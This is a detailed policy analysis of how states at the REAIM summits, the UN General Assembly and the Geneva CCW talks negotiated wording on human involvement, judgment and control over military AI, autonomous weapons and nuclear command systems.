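| | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main wording on people | "human oversight" | "human involvement"; "human judgement and control over the use of force" | "human involvement"; "human judgement" for decision support |
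| Nuclear weapons | Nothing | "human control and involvement" | Nothing |
| States attending | About 80 | 96 | 85 |
| States endorsing | 57 to 60 or more | 61 | 35 on the day, later 45 |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Russia | Did not endorse | Not invited | Did not endorse |

About two thirds of the countries on the Spanish list are European. The list also includes Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Kenya and Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons. Norway and the Philippines are also on it, although neither had endorsed the Political Declaration by March 2024.

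### Why the United States and China left

When Just Security published *Artificial Urgency* (2026) soon after the summit, no government had officially explained its decision on the A Coruña text. The article argues that the absence of China, Russia, Israel and the United States "cannot be decoupled" from the move to more detailed measures. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, likewise told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text.

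Firmer wording does not convincingly explain the American decision. The A Coruña text's measures on testing, legal reviews, training and audits are close to those the United States had asked other governments to endorse in 2023, and countries need only share information "where consistent with national security". The language on the role of people had become easier for Washington to accept. It no longer mentioned human control, kept the word "judgement", and made the right degree of involvement depend on context, much as American diplomats have always done.

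American policy had changed much more than the wording had. The administration that took office in January 2025 stopped promoting the Political Declaration, although its text had not changed. According to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, the United States voted for a General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2024 and against its successor in 2025. The Netherlands and South Korea, the founders of REAIM, sponsored both resolutions.

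The United States had directed its objections to the 2025 resolution at the UN. REAIM is not a UN process, so those objections do not explain why the United States stayed off the A Coruña list. American officials may have disliked a paragraph noting the adoption of both UN resolutions, but a government that wanted to join could probably have accepted it.

US relations with European allies had also worsened, and several people at the summit told Reuters that this tension had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions concern at the time that the United States might annex Greenland. The Spanish list includes 22 of the European Union's 27 members. The missing five, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia, are all NATO members on the eastern side of the alliance. Their absence is consistent with two explanations. Governments there have strong reasons not to annoy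 Washington, and they also have strong reasons not to limit their own weapons while Russia develops its own. Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans described the second problem as a "prisoner's dilemma" between responsible restrictions and the fear of falling behind adversaries.

China left earlier, declining to endorse the Blueprint in September 2024, before the change of government in Washington (Lee, *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*). In its reply, the Chinese foreign ministry did not give a reason, but a spokesperson listed China's principles for governing AI and promised to remain open and constructive (Global Times, *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit*, 2024).

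The principle of human control was probably not the reason China withheld its endorsement. RSIS (2025) noted that the Chinese and American leaders agreed at a summit in Lima in late 2024 that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. In A Coruña, Li Chijiang, head of the Chinese delegation, called on all countries to ensure that "relevant weapon systems always remain under human control", according to a statement translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Taken at face value, this is firmer than anything in the text that China declined to endorse there, but its force depends on what China means by "relevant" and "control".

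Geopolitechs also summarises an article by Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily. Jin attributes China's decision in A Coruña to the vagueness of "responsible use", the lack of any mechanism to offset the lead of countries that developed military AI early, and a fear that the rules would entrench Western dominance. Jin adds that China needs room to develop its own systems. These are a journalist's reasons, and they don't fit together very well, because a text as vague as Jin describes would not have constrained China much.

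China's preference for working through the UN does not explain the change either, because Reuters reported the same preference in February 2023, when China signed the Call to Action. But the text had changed by the Seoul summit. The Blueprint encourages states to exchange information, build mutual confidence and develop legal reviews. It also acknowledges the US-led Political Declaration by name, which the Call to Action could not have done because the Declaration was not yet final. Any of these changes could have bothered Beijing, so firmer wording may well have mattered for China, but the change in politics is the better explanation for the United States.

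A delay may also have reduced support for the third summit. The organisers had first planned it for the second half of 2025, and RSIS thinks governments lost momentum in the meantime. As of late February 2026, nobody had announced a fourth summit.

### Whether involvement is enough

"Involvement" sets a lower standard than "appropriate human judgment" or "meaningful human control". An officer who taps "approve" every four seconds without reading is involved in each strike but may be exercising neither judgment nor control. The Blueprint partly addresses this by linking involvement to measures on judgment and control. Pathways to Action doesn't make that link for autonomous weapons, so the criticism applies more strongly to it.

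Campaigners have made a similar complaint about oversight. At informal talks in Geneva in June, the Stop Killer Robots Youth Network (2026) told governments that automation bias and time pressure undermine accountable decisions even where oversight is "nominally present", and insisted on meaningful human control as a "non-negotiable standard". Before the A Coruña text came out, its parent campaign, Stop Killer Robots (2026), had objected that "unenforceable guidelines" would not be enough and that governments needed to make law. Even a summit text that demanded full human control would not meet that objection, because it would not bind anyone.

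The organisers have mostly replied by explaining the summits' purpose. The Dutch government had assigned autonomous weapons to other forums from the start, and the Blueprint is explicitly "without prejudice" to the discussions there. This answer is partly fair, because a term that also has to cover intelligence analysis and logistics cannot be very exact about attacks, and negotiators in Geneva remain free to agree on something stricter. But the Blueprint does address the use of force, and without going into the design of particular weapons, it could have required that people be able to exercise judgment and control.

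Another reply is that the texts are steps towards something stronger. In a closing speech published by the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024), the minister chairing the Seoul summit called the Blueprint "our foundation" and promised to turn its principles into concrete actions. The third summit, in A Coruña, did this for testing, training and record-keeping, but it weakened the standard for human control. Brekelmans argued in Seoul that "we will never have the whole world on board", as DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* reported. This would be a good reason to accept fewer signatures in exchange for a clearer standard, but the standard on control agreed in A Coruña was vaguer and still attracted fewer signatures.

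Jeroen van der Vlugt, the Dutch defence ministry's chief information officer, said in A Coruña that the rule that a person must always trigger the weapon was outdated and no longer held even for conventional systems. He wanted rules that define responsibility along the whole chain of command and throughout a system's life. He is right about many existing weapons, and neither "appropriate human judgment" nor "meaningful human control" necessarily requires a person to trigger every shot. But his proposal would establish only who is responsible for a strike, not whether anyone could still call it off.

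## UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons

The UN General Assembly has taken up autonomous weapons every year since 2023. All 193 members can vote, and the UN publishes how each one voted, whereas a government that dislikes a summit text can decline to endorse it without giving a reason. The Assembly's resolutions have passed by large majorities, but their wording on the role of people has been weak.

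A draft resolution goes first to the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, which includes every UN member state. The committee votes in October or November, and the full Assembly usually votes in December. A resolution's preamble sets out the Assembly's reasons and concerns, and its numbered operative paragraphs contain the requests and decisions. A phrase in the preamble therefore shows what a majority was willing to affirm, but does not request any action.

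### Three resolutions and "the role of humans"

The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, 78/241, on 22 December 2023, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against it. In an operative paragraph, the Assembly asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views on the weapons, including on "the role of humans in the use of force", and to report back the following year. That phrase covers both a person who sets a search area before launch and one who approves every shot, so the Assembly could raise the question without choosing between "judgment" and "control".

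Austria and 27 co-sponsors proposed the second resolution, 79/62, which the Assembly adopted on 2 December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that the resolution did not mandate treaty negotiations because a few states, notably the United States, had vigorously opposed them. Instead, the resolution set up informal consultations in New York in 2025. These were open to every UN member, including more than 60 that have not joined the CCW, and to the Red Cross, campaigners, scientists and industry.

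In resolution 80/57, of 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly stressed "the importance of the role of humans in the use of force". The phrase is in the eleventh of thirteen preamble paragraphs, and none of the four operative paragraphs mentions human control or judgment. The preamble's reasons for the human role are to ensure responsibility and accountability and to help states comply with international law. This reasoning treats the human role as a means to lawful use, which is close to the American argument about control. The preamble paragraph omits the campaigners' argument from dignity.

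The third resolution also scheduled no new talks in New York and sent the work back to Geneva, where decisions require consensus. Stop Killer Robots (2025) was disappointed that the text did not launch negotiations and turned to the remaining Geneva sessions.

| Resolution | First Committee | Full Assembly | Voted against in the full Assembly | What it set in motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia | A survey of governments' views |
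| 79/62 (2024) | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | Informal consultations in New York |
| 80/57 (2025) | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Further work in Geneva "with a view to future negotiations" |

The committee went further in October 2026, when it called for negotiations. The five opponents were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

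Votes in favour in the General Assembly rose from 152 in 2023 to 166 in 2024, probably more because of attendance than growing support. The 2023 vote took place three days before Christmas, and only 167 countries voted or abstained, compared with 184 a year later. Human Rights Watch read the 2024 result as a sign of "wide and growing" support. Support was wide, but it barely changed in the First Committee, where 164 countries voted in favour in 2023 and 163 in 2026. It was therefore already close to its present level when the first resolution came up, and three years of resolutions have persuaded few of the remaining governments.

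### What the opponents objected to

Members can ask for separate votes on single paragraphs, so the record shows which parts of a text members disputed. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists eleven such votes on resolution 80/57. The United States, Iran and Russia had requested votes on the text. None of the eleven was on the paragraph about the role of humans.

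In the full Assembly, the paragraph asking CCW parties to complete their work "with a view to future negotiations" drew the most votes against (138 to 5, with 14 abstentions). Four countries voted against keeping the subject on the next year's agenda, and three voted against the paragraph on the secretary-general's calls for a treaty. The opponents were mainly resisting negotiations and the Assembly's involvement. They had little reason to oppose the wording on the role of humans, because it rules out no weapon that any of them owns.

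Russia had made a similar objection from the start. In 2023 the Russian delegate, Mr Belousov, announced votes against four paragraphs, according to the UN General Assembly's meeting record. Two of these were the operative paragraphs that invited views from outside government and put the subject on the next year's agenda. Russia complained that the text undermined the CCW. It repeated the complaint a year later, when it voted against ten paragraphs, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024).

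This complaint has some merit, since a second forum can take attention from the first, and armed forces have more reason to follow rules that the main military powers helped to write. But Russia voted against the 2025 text even though it supported the Geneva group and asked it to finish its work. Russia can also block any agreement in Geneva, which gives it a reason to keep the subject there.

The United States voted for the first two resolutions and against the third. The third was in some ways easier for American diplomats to accept, because it created no new forum and left the human role undefined. They may have objected to its reference to future negotiations, but the United States also reversed its vote on military AI that year, so the main reason is probably the change of administration.

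A few governments, by contrast, stopped opposing the resolutions or abstaining on them. India opposed the first resolution and abstained on the second, but it neither opposed the third nor abstained on it. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine abstained in 2024, but only Poland abstained again in 2025. The other five may have found it easier to support work in a forum that needs the agreement of all the major military powers. China abstained on all three resolutions.

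### The secretary-general's report and his deadline

In August 2024, António Guterres published A/79/88, the report that the first resolution requested. It draws on 58 submissions from more than 73 countries, some of which wrote jointly, and another 33 from the Red Cross and civil society groups. Many contributors were frustrated that the Geneva group had made no notable progress after years of talks, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*.

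Most governments that want a treaty use the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch summarises their usual proposal as a ban on weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, or that target people, and rules to ensure that nobody uses other autonomous weapons without such control. The proposal therefore uses the phrase both to distinguish banned weapons from permitted ones and to limit how armed forces may use the permitted ones.

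Other supporters have used looser language. According to the United Nations account of the meeting, Egypt's delegate warned after the committee's 2023 vote that an algorithm must not be "in full control" of decisions involving killing. Read literally, this rules out much less than the campaigners' proposal. For example, the software in a radar-hunting munition picks the target, but it is not in full control if a crew chooses the district and the type of radar.

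Guterres has described the human role in several ways. In a policy brief of July 2023, *A New Agenda for Peace*, he called for a treaty by 2026 that would ban lethal autonomous weapons "that function without human control or oversight" and that cannot be used lawfully, and would regulate other autonomous weapons. Under the "or" in that wording, a weapon that someone merely watched would have oversight, so it might be regulated rather than banned. In September 2025 he told the Security Council that people must always "retain authority over life-and-death decisions" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Authority is a third concept, closer to command than to control, because a commander can have authority over a weapon that nobody can recall.

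News reports differ on whether the 2026 target was for starting negotiations or finishing them. Computer Weekly reports that on 5 October 2023 Guterres and the Red Cross president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly urged governments to launch negotiations and conclude them by 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, confirmed in November 2026 that Guterres had wanted a binding instrument "negotiated and even concluded" within the year, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026).

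The Assembly never fully adopted this target, and its resolutions referred to it more weakly over time. The 2024 resolution noted Guterres's repeated calls "to urgently conclude negotiations". The 2025 resolution noted only his calls "to commence" them, gave no date, and added his remark that the work in Geneva was moving in the right direction. The softer wording may have helped to keep a large majority, but it also freed governments from a deadline they were about to miss. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026 (WFTV, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, 2026), so his successor will take over the call for a treaty without a target date.

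### Military AI and nuclear command

On the day it adopted resolution 80/57, the Assembly also adopted two resolutions on AI. One deals with military AI generally, and the other with AI in nuclear command systems.

The Assembly adopted the general resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China, which abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution, neither opposed this one nor abstained. The resolution urges states to address the opportunities and challenges of military AI. Its main practical result was the informal exchanges of June 2026.

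The American delegation nevertheless described the resolution as a step towards "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. This makes more sense as an objection to where such meetings could lead than to the three-day meeting itself, which had no power to decide anything. The resolution did ask participants to consider next steps.

The nuclear resolution has by far the firmest wording of the December 2025 resolutions. In its first operative paragraph, the Assembly "demands" that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. The paragraph, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), does not define control, but neither does it qualify the term with "appropriate" or make it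 depend on context. Because the paragraph joins control and oversight with "and", only watching the system would not be enough.

Mexico introduced the draft. Its delegate told the First Committee that consultations had begun in July 2025 and that the text created no new process and had no budgetary cost, according to the machine-generated transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). The Assembly adopted the draft by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution on autonomous weapons received 46 more votes in favour on the same day.

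Most of the 46-vote difference in support is probably due to the subject, nuclear weapons, rather than to the firm wording on human control. On the same day, 119 countries voted for a resolution supporting the treaty banning nuclear weapons, almost the same number as voted for Mexico's text. However, 45 countries voted against that resolution and only 9 against Mexico's. Many governments that reject the ban treaty were evidently unwilling to vote against human control of nuclear weapons, even if they would not vote for it in this form.

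### Why nuclear-armed states voted no

Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons or are believed to have them: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan did not vote against the text.

The opponents may still have supported human control over nuclear launches. Britain, France and the United States had already promised it in 2022, and the American and Chinese leaders agreed on the principle in 2024. India's representative told the UN in October 2026 that the decision to use nuclear weapons "should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

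India's principle and Mexico's text may differ in what people have to control. India's principle covers a decision, while Mexico's text covers whole systems, including the satellites and radars that detect an attack, the software that sorts their data and the links that carry orders. If a president personally decided whether to launch, but nobody had checked the software's classification of a radar track as a missile, that would satisfy India's principle but probably not Mexico's text. The gap is narrower for Britain, France and the United States, because their promise also covers actions that inform a decision.

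Much of the remaining disagreement is probably about who sets the terms. A government can interpret and change a policy it announces itself, but in Mexico's text a majority made up almost entirely of countries without nuclear weapons makes a demand of those that have them. The text also links human control to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, which Mexico's delegate called the only guarantee against the risk. A nuclear-armed state might accept human control and still refuse to vote for a sentence that treats its arsenal as something to be eliminated.

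Klare considers the American vote consistent with the administration's wider aim of dominance in AI and its dislike of international controls on the technology. That is plausible, but it does not explain the British and French votes, since neither country opposed the general resolution on military AI. Their objection must have had more to do with nuclear weapons than with AI or the UN.

The weakness of this argument against outside demands is that a command system's failure would also harm many countries that have no nuclear weapons and no other way to influence how the system works. Experts whom Klare cites fear that false or corrupted data could lead to a hasty launch, even if a person makes the final decision. National promises do little to reassure other countries, because governments keep the details of these systems secret. Mexico's text requires no inspections or reporting, so it would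 not have exposed those details, and the nuclear-armed states had little to lose by accepting it.

States without nuclear weapons have continued to call for human control of weapons. At a UN conference in early December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons urged all nine nuclear-armed countries to ensure it, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. All nine boycotted the conference.

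### What a majority can do for a phrase

When the Geneva talks stall, a majority in the General Assembly can keep the subject under discussion by commissioning reports, setting up meetings and holding yearly votes that make governments take a public position. Such a vote made the American reversal of 2025 more visible than staying away from a summit would have. The votes also give negotiators in Geneva evidence that few states oppose a treaty, although the consensus rule lets those states disregard it.

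Repeated resolutions can also contribute to customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that General Assembly resolutions can be evidence that states accept a rule as law. But it found that a long series of resolutions against nuclear weapons fell short of showing this, partly because many states had voted against them or abstained. Mexico's text has the same problem, with 53 countries opposed or abstaining. The resolutions on autonomous weapons have much broader support, but they contain hardly any rules a court could recognize, because phrases like "the importance of the role of humans" don't set an obligation that a state could violate.

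A majority in the General Assembly can start treaty negotiations outside Geneva. In 2016 the Assembly voted by majority to start negotiations on the nuclear ban treaty, which came into force in January 2021. It has also adopted a treaty that was blocked elsewhere. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that worked by consensus, and the Assembly then adopted the same text by a vote. Stop Killer Robots (2026) has also argued that Article 8 of the CCW lets a majority of the parties start negotiations if they cannot agree on a mandate by consensus.

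Such a treaty could include and define "meaningful human control" without American or Russian consent. It would bind only the states that joined, and members and non-members could remain far apart, as they have over the nuclear ban treaty. Campaigners reply that a treaty can change the behaviour of countries outside it by making a weapon disreputable. They point to the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, after which many countries that never joined stopped producing or exporting them. That example has weakened since 2025, when Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave the mine treaty because of the threat from Russia. Four of the five had also abstained in votes on autonomous weapons or did not later join the endorsers in A Coruña, so a strict treaty might lose even some of the European governments that now vote for negotiations.

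## The Geneva weapons talks and their compromise wording

The CCW's members decided in 2013 to hold an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The present expert group took over in 2017. In 2019 it agreed on eleven guiding principles, which the United States helped to draft, according to the Lieber Institute. The principles affirm that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that people cannot hand their responsibility to machines. They use the neutral term "human-machine interaction" for people's role, so members did not have to choose between "judgment" and "control". The group's 2023 report added that states must ensure compliance with international law throughout a weapon's life cycle, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*.

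Later in 2023 the CCW's members asked the group to formulate, by consensus, the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so delegates were to write the contents of an agreement before anyone decided whether it would be a treaty. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, turned governments' proposals into a rolling text in 2024. He was still revising it in the last week of the talks, in September 2026.

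### From "context-appropriate" to "control and human judgment"

According to Digital Watch, the November 2024 version of the GGE on LAWS draft tied one of its prohibitions to human control and judgement. The prohibitions in the version of 18 December 2025 mention neither. They ban the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. A separate paragraph states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the weapons' use and effects within international law.

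This was a large change from the ban campaigners wanted on weapons without meaningful human control. Under the December draft, states need control to lawfully use weapons that are not on the prohibited list, but a lack of control does not by itself put a weapon on that list.

The phrase combined "control", the campaigners' word, with "context-appropriate", which reflected the American view that the right human role depends on circumstances. It did not settle what either side meant. According to Reaching Critical Will, the chair had asked delegations at an online consultation in May 2025 what they understood by it.

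The compromise did not satisfy the US delegation, which refused to accept "human control" at the March 2026 session and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Good faith and care describe how a person behaves, and a person can show both while using a weapon that nobody can stop. Many delegations objected that the US phrase would not protect civilians. Pakistan argued that the group should ask whether a safeguard could meet the challenges of this century, not whether its wording already appeared in humanitarian law.

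In den Bosch circulated a new rolling text on 5 June and included it in the draft final report of 7 July. He gave these dates when opening the last session, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of unofficial, machine-made transcripts. The ICRC (2026) noted in an August working paper that the July draft required "human judgement and control", so the phrase no longer included "context-appropriate". Norway's delegate later said the draft also made clear that the phrase did not necessarily mean constant direct human control.

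By 1 September the chair was proposing "control and human judgment", and the group kept that word order in the report it adopted on 4 September. Türkiye's delegate used it to describe the text on the last day, as did in den Bosch when he presented the report to governments the following week. Human Rights Watch summarised the report as affirming that "human control and judgment" are required, which restored the word "human" before "control" after the negotiators had just removed it.

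The document list from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) includes two rolling texts, two draft reports and two sets of additional suggestions from the chair, all from the nine months before the report's adoption.

### Which weapons the text covers

The December draft describes an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. Under this wording, a launcher, a radar and a computer several kilometres away could together form one weapon system. The description partly addresses CSIS's complaint that people still picture an autonomous weapon as a single drone.

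Delegations argued about this paragraph until the last day. According to the machine-made United Nations transcript, in den Bosch stated for the record before the group adopted the report that he understood a weapon to fall under the text because of what it can do, regardless of its designers' purpose or its primary function. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on purpose and function. A warship's missile defence that can select and engage targets by itself therefore counts, even if its designers intended the automatic mode only as a backup. By contrast, the US directive's exemptions from senior review depend on how the Pentagon intends to use a weapon.

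The word "lethal" in the group's name is misleading, because the December draft includes weapons that can be used only to damage objects, and so covers the radar-hunting munition. The draft does not cover decision-support software, so its wording on judgment and control does not apply to an officer who approves a list of radar sites.

The broad definition made strict rules harder to agree on. It covers missile defences that dozens of countries rely on, so any rule requiring people to intervene during an attack would apply to those too.

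### Why the order of the words mattered

Governments that were wary of human control welcomed the change from "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment", even though putting "control" first looks like a gain for the campaigners. The word "human" describes both nouns in the first phrase but only "judgment" in the second.

Israel explained its objection to the old order on 1 September, according to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon's debate. Its delegate argued that presenting "human judgment and control" as one concept could lead readers to think that somebody must control the weapon continuously while it operates. The delegate said that people can exercise judgment when they design the weapon, program its limits, plan a mission and decide to activate the weapon.

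Britain's delegate gave a different reason, arguing that human mechanisms are only some of the controls that may be needed to comply with the law. On this view, a person must make the legal judgments, and controls on people and machines then put those judgments into effect. A timer that destroys a munition after twenty minutes is one such control, although nobody operates it.

Pakistan replied that people also take the measures that limit a weapon, by choosing where it operates, setting how long it may search, defining its targets and keeping the ability to switch it off. Pakistan's delegate warned that if the text attached "human" only to "judgment", readers might conclude that a machine could control itself.

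Finland gave an example of this reading in the same debate. Its delegate pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return, after which people can no longer abort the attack, and added that an autonomous weapon's "onboard intelligence and self-control" could still abort it. This could save lives, for example if a munition recognised a school bus beside the radar and turned away. But the munition would be acting on its own classification of the bus, and the crew would not have controlled that decision.

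Norway was very sceptical of the reversal and said that "human judgment and control" was already a major concession. Belgium also recalled that many delegations, including its own, had started from "meaningful human control". Austria had wanted that standard too, and in 2018 it joined Brazil and Chile in proposing negotiations on a treaty to ensure meaningful human control over the weapons' critical functions.

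Sri Lanka wanted "judgment" to come before "control" in the text because criminal liability for war crimes depends on what a person knew and intended. Its delegate feared that reversing the words would reduce the human role to technical oversight. Several African states had argued that judgment comes before control and informs it. Pakistan cited this argument against the new word order, while Japan cited it but still supported the change.

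China also preferred the original wording, but it considered control more important than judgment because people exercise judgment as part of controlling a weapon's effects. This is nearly the reverse of the American view, in which control is one means of carrying out a judgment.

Greece's position shows how the chair got most delegations to accept the change. Its delegate preferred "human judgment and control" but could support the new wording because the next sentence made clear that human beings exercise the control. Bulgaria and Canada also made their agreement depend on that sentence. The reversal probably makes little practical difference with that sentence in place, but Pakistan's concern would be much harder to answer without it.

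### A judgment at launch or during the attack

The sentence that reassured Greece also caused a more important dispute. In it, the chair proposed that people could exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determine from the attack's anticipated effects that it will comply with humanitarian law.

Norway thought this implied that a decision before activation was always enough. Its delegate agreed that this was sometimes true, but pointed to the duty of "constant care" in the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which may require attackers to reassess as circumstances change. Pakistan objected to the word "provided" because a state could predict in good faith that an attack would be lawful and treat the requirement as satisfied, regardless of its ability to restrain the weapon afterwards.

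Ireland proposed that people must also remain able to give effect to their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore's delegate thought this would require constant human control, which contradicts the idea of an autonomous weapon. An air-defence crew with only seconds before a missile arrives could not intervene meaningfully. Finland said it could accept Ireland's proposal without the quoted phrase.

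Norway, which had proposed a variation on Ireland's wording, answered that its proposal did not require constant control. If the law calls for a new judgment during an operation, somebody must be able to apply that judgment to the weapon at that point. A missile interceptor may reach its target before the law calls for another judgment, but a munition that circles over a district for an hour is more likely to require one.

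Pakistan described the underlying disagreement as one between care and capacity. Care is a standard of conduct that a commander can meet with any weapon by planning diligently. Capacity is the ability to act, which even a careful crew lacks if its munition has no data link.

Sari (2026) supports the case for a continuing duty by arguing that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object that the weapon selects. That duty therefore continues until someone or something has identified the target, and nobody can discharge it completely at activation. The argument does not necessarily require a person to perform every part of the verification, because an operator can gather some information and a sensor can supply the rest. But it is a reason to doubt that a lawful decision at launch is sufficient.

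Israel objected to the chair's sentence for the opposite reason. It feared that "determine" would require a human decision about each use, and said that humanitarian law contains no such requirement. Israel wanted the paragraph to specify the lawful result rather than the process for reaching it.

The US delegation was more flexible than it had been in March. According to Pakistan's account, the US delegate proposed that morning that people should give effect to their judgments "through direct or indirect control", including measures taken before use. In the afternoon, the US proposed that, "to the extent feasible", people should be able to call off, pause or redirect a strike, or at least watch the weapon and step in. The delegate offered this in response to Ireland's concern about long gaps between judgment and effect.

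This was a substantial offer, and more specific than much of the American policy on judgment. Its weakness is the word "feasible". A crew cannot feasibly recall a munition that has no data link, so whether they must keep the option of recalling it may depend on what engineers built years earlier. The American offer would have been much stronger if it had also required engineers to consider a data link when designing a munition for long searches.

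### The measures behind the phrase

Most delegations treated the phrase on context-appropriate judgment and control as a package with the measures that followed it. Under the December draft, states "should ensure" such judgment and control through a list of measures, which delegations were still revising in September.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Chair's texts, 1–3 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
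| Command and assessment | A responsible chain of command and control; a human assesses legal obligations; due regard for ethics | The same subjects, which the chair divided into two measures |
| Limits on effects | Users can anticipate and control effects, including through limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Limits on target types, duration and area remain; the number of engagements disappears |
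| Changes to the mission | The weapon cannot significantly change mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning | A human must carry out or authorise any "material" change |
| Ending the mission | Timely deactivation, or mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | Timely deactivation or neutralisation |
| Place and objects | A defined perimeter and use only against military objects | No separate measure |

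None of the December measures requires a person to approve each target, but together they restrict a weapon more than the phrase does. If a munition may attack only one type of radar, within four square kilometres and for ten minutes, its crew has a fairly good idea of what could happen.

The limit on the number of engagements was especially valuable because it would stop one decision from authorising an unlimited series of strikes. Norway described it as a practical way to require a new authorisation after a certain number of engagements. The chair left it out of the September suggestions. Norway accepted that "scale of operation" already covered the limit but wanted the more concrete wording back, as did Nigeria and the Red Cross. Denmark welcomed the deletion.

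Delegations also disagreed about whether states had to apply all of the measures. Israel regarded them as "practical tools" to use in particular circumstances, and Australia refused to make them compulsory in every case. The Red Cross representative argued that they were already a minimum. The measures set no maximum area or time and often required only that users *could* do something, so making them optional would leave very little required of states.

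The Red Cross was right that the list prescribed little. A government could satisfy the limit on duration with a search of ten minutes or ten days, as long as it could explain the choice. But Australia's position also had some merit, because a deactivation mechanism that suits a loitering munition may be pointless on an interceptor that flies for six seconds. A text could have required some measures for every weapon and made the rest depend on the weapon's speed and time in operation.

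In its proposal, the United States considered three measures necessary in every attack: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the anticipated effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. How much a commander had to do would depend on what was feasible. The US delegate also wanted to strengthen the measure on effects, because the law requires people to limit harm to civilians, not just to be able to limit it.

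Other American changes would have weakened the list. The United States objected on practical and legal grounds to the measure on mission parameters. It also objected to requiring "timely" deactivation, because humanitarian law sets no general time limit on weapons. It proposed instead feasible measures to deactivate a weapon once it "no longer serves the military purpose" for which it was activated. Under this wording, a munition still searching for radars could continue. The CCW's existing protocol on mines contains a similar rule on deactivation.

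China defended the words "human judgment and control" but wanted them to require much less. It considered the limits on duration and geographical scope too restrictive and proposed keeping only the limits on types of targets. Its delegate also wanted designers to include deactivation and self-destruction capabilities "as needed". A government's support for the phrase is therefore a poor guide to how much control it would accept.

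Belgium noticed a gap in the measure on changes to the mission. The chair's text required "a human" to authorise a change but did not specify who. In theory, an employee of the manufacturer with no part in the operation could approve a change proposed by the weapon. Belgium wanted the authorisation to come from someone operating the system.

Israel wanted to prohibit only changes that would violate humanitarian law. Its delegate argued that a system could make lawful updates within limits set beforehand without involving a person in real time. Türkiye later recorded a similar view: the final measure did not prevent autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within parameters a person had already authorised.

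Switzerland thought the group had already reduced the practical measures considerably, "perhaps already too much", but supported keeping what was left.

### What the final report left out

In den Bosch circulated a revised draft on Thursday, 3 September, with a day and a half of talks remaining. It omitted the paragraph against states manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, and that "should" might weaken states' existing obligations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion, though Brazil expected later talks to deal with the subject.

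More cuts followed before the group adopted the report on Friday night. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version does not refer to design and development, to ethical considerations, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The organization blames these omissions on changes demanded by "certain states, including Russia and the United States".

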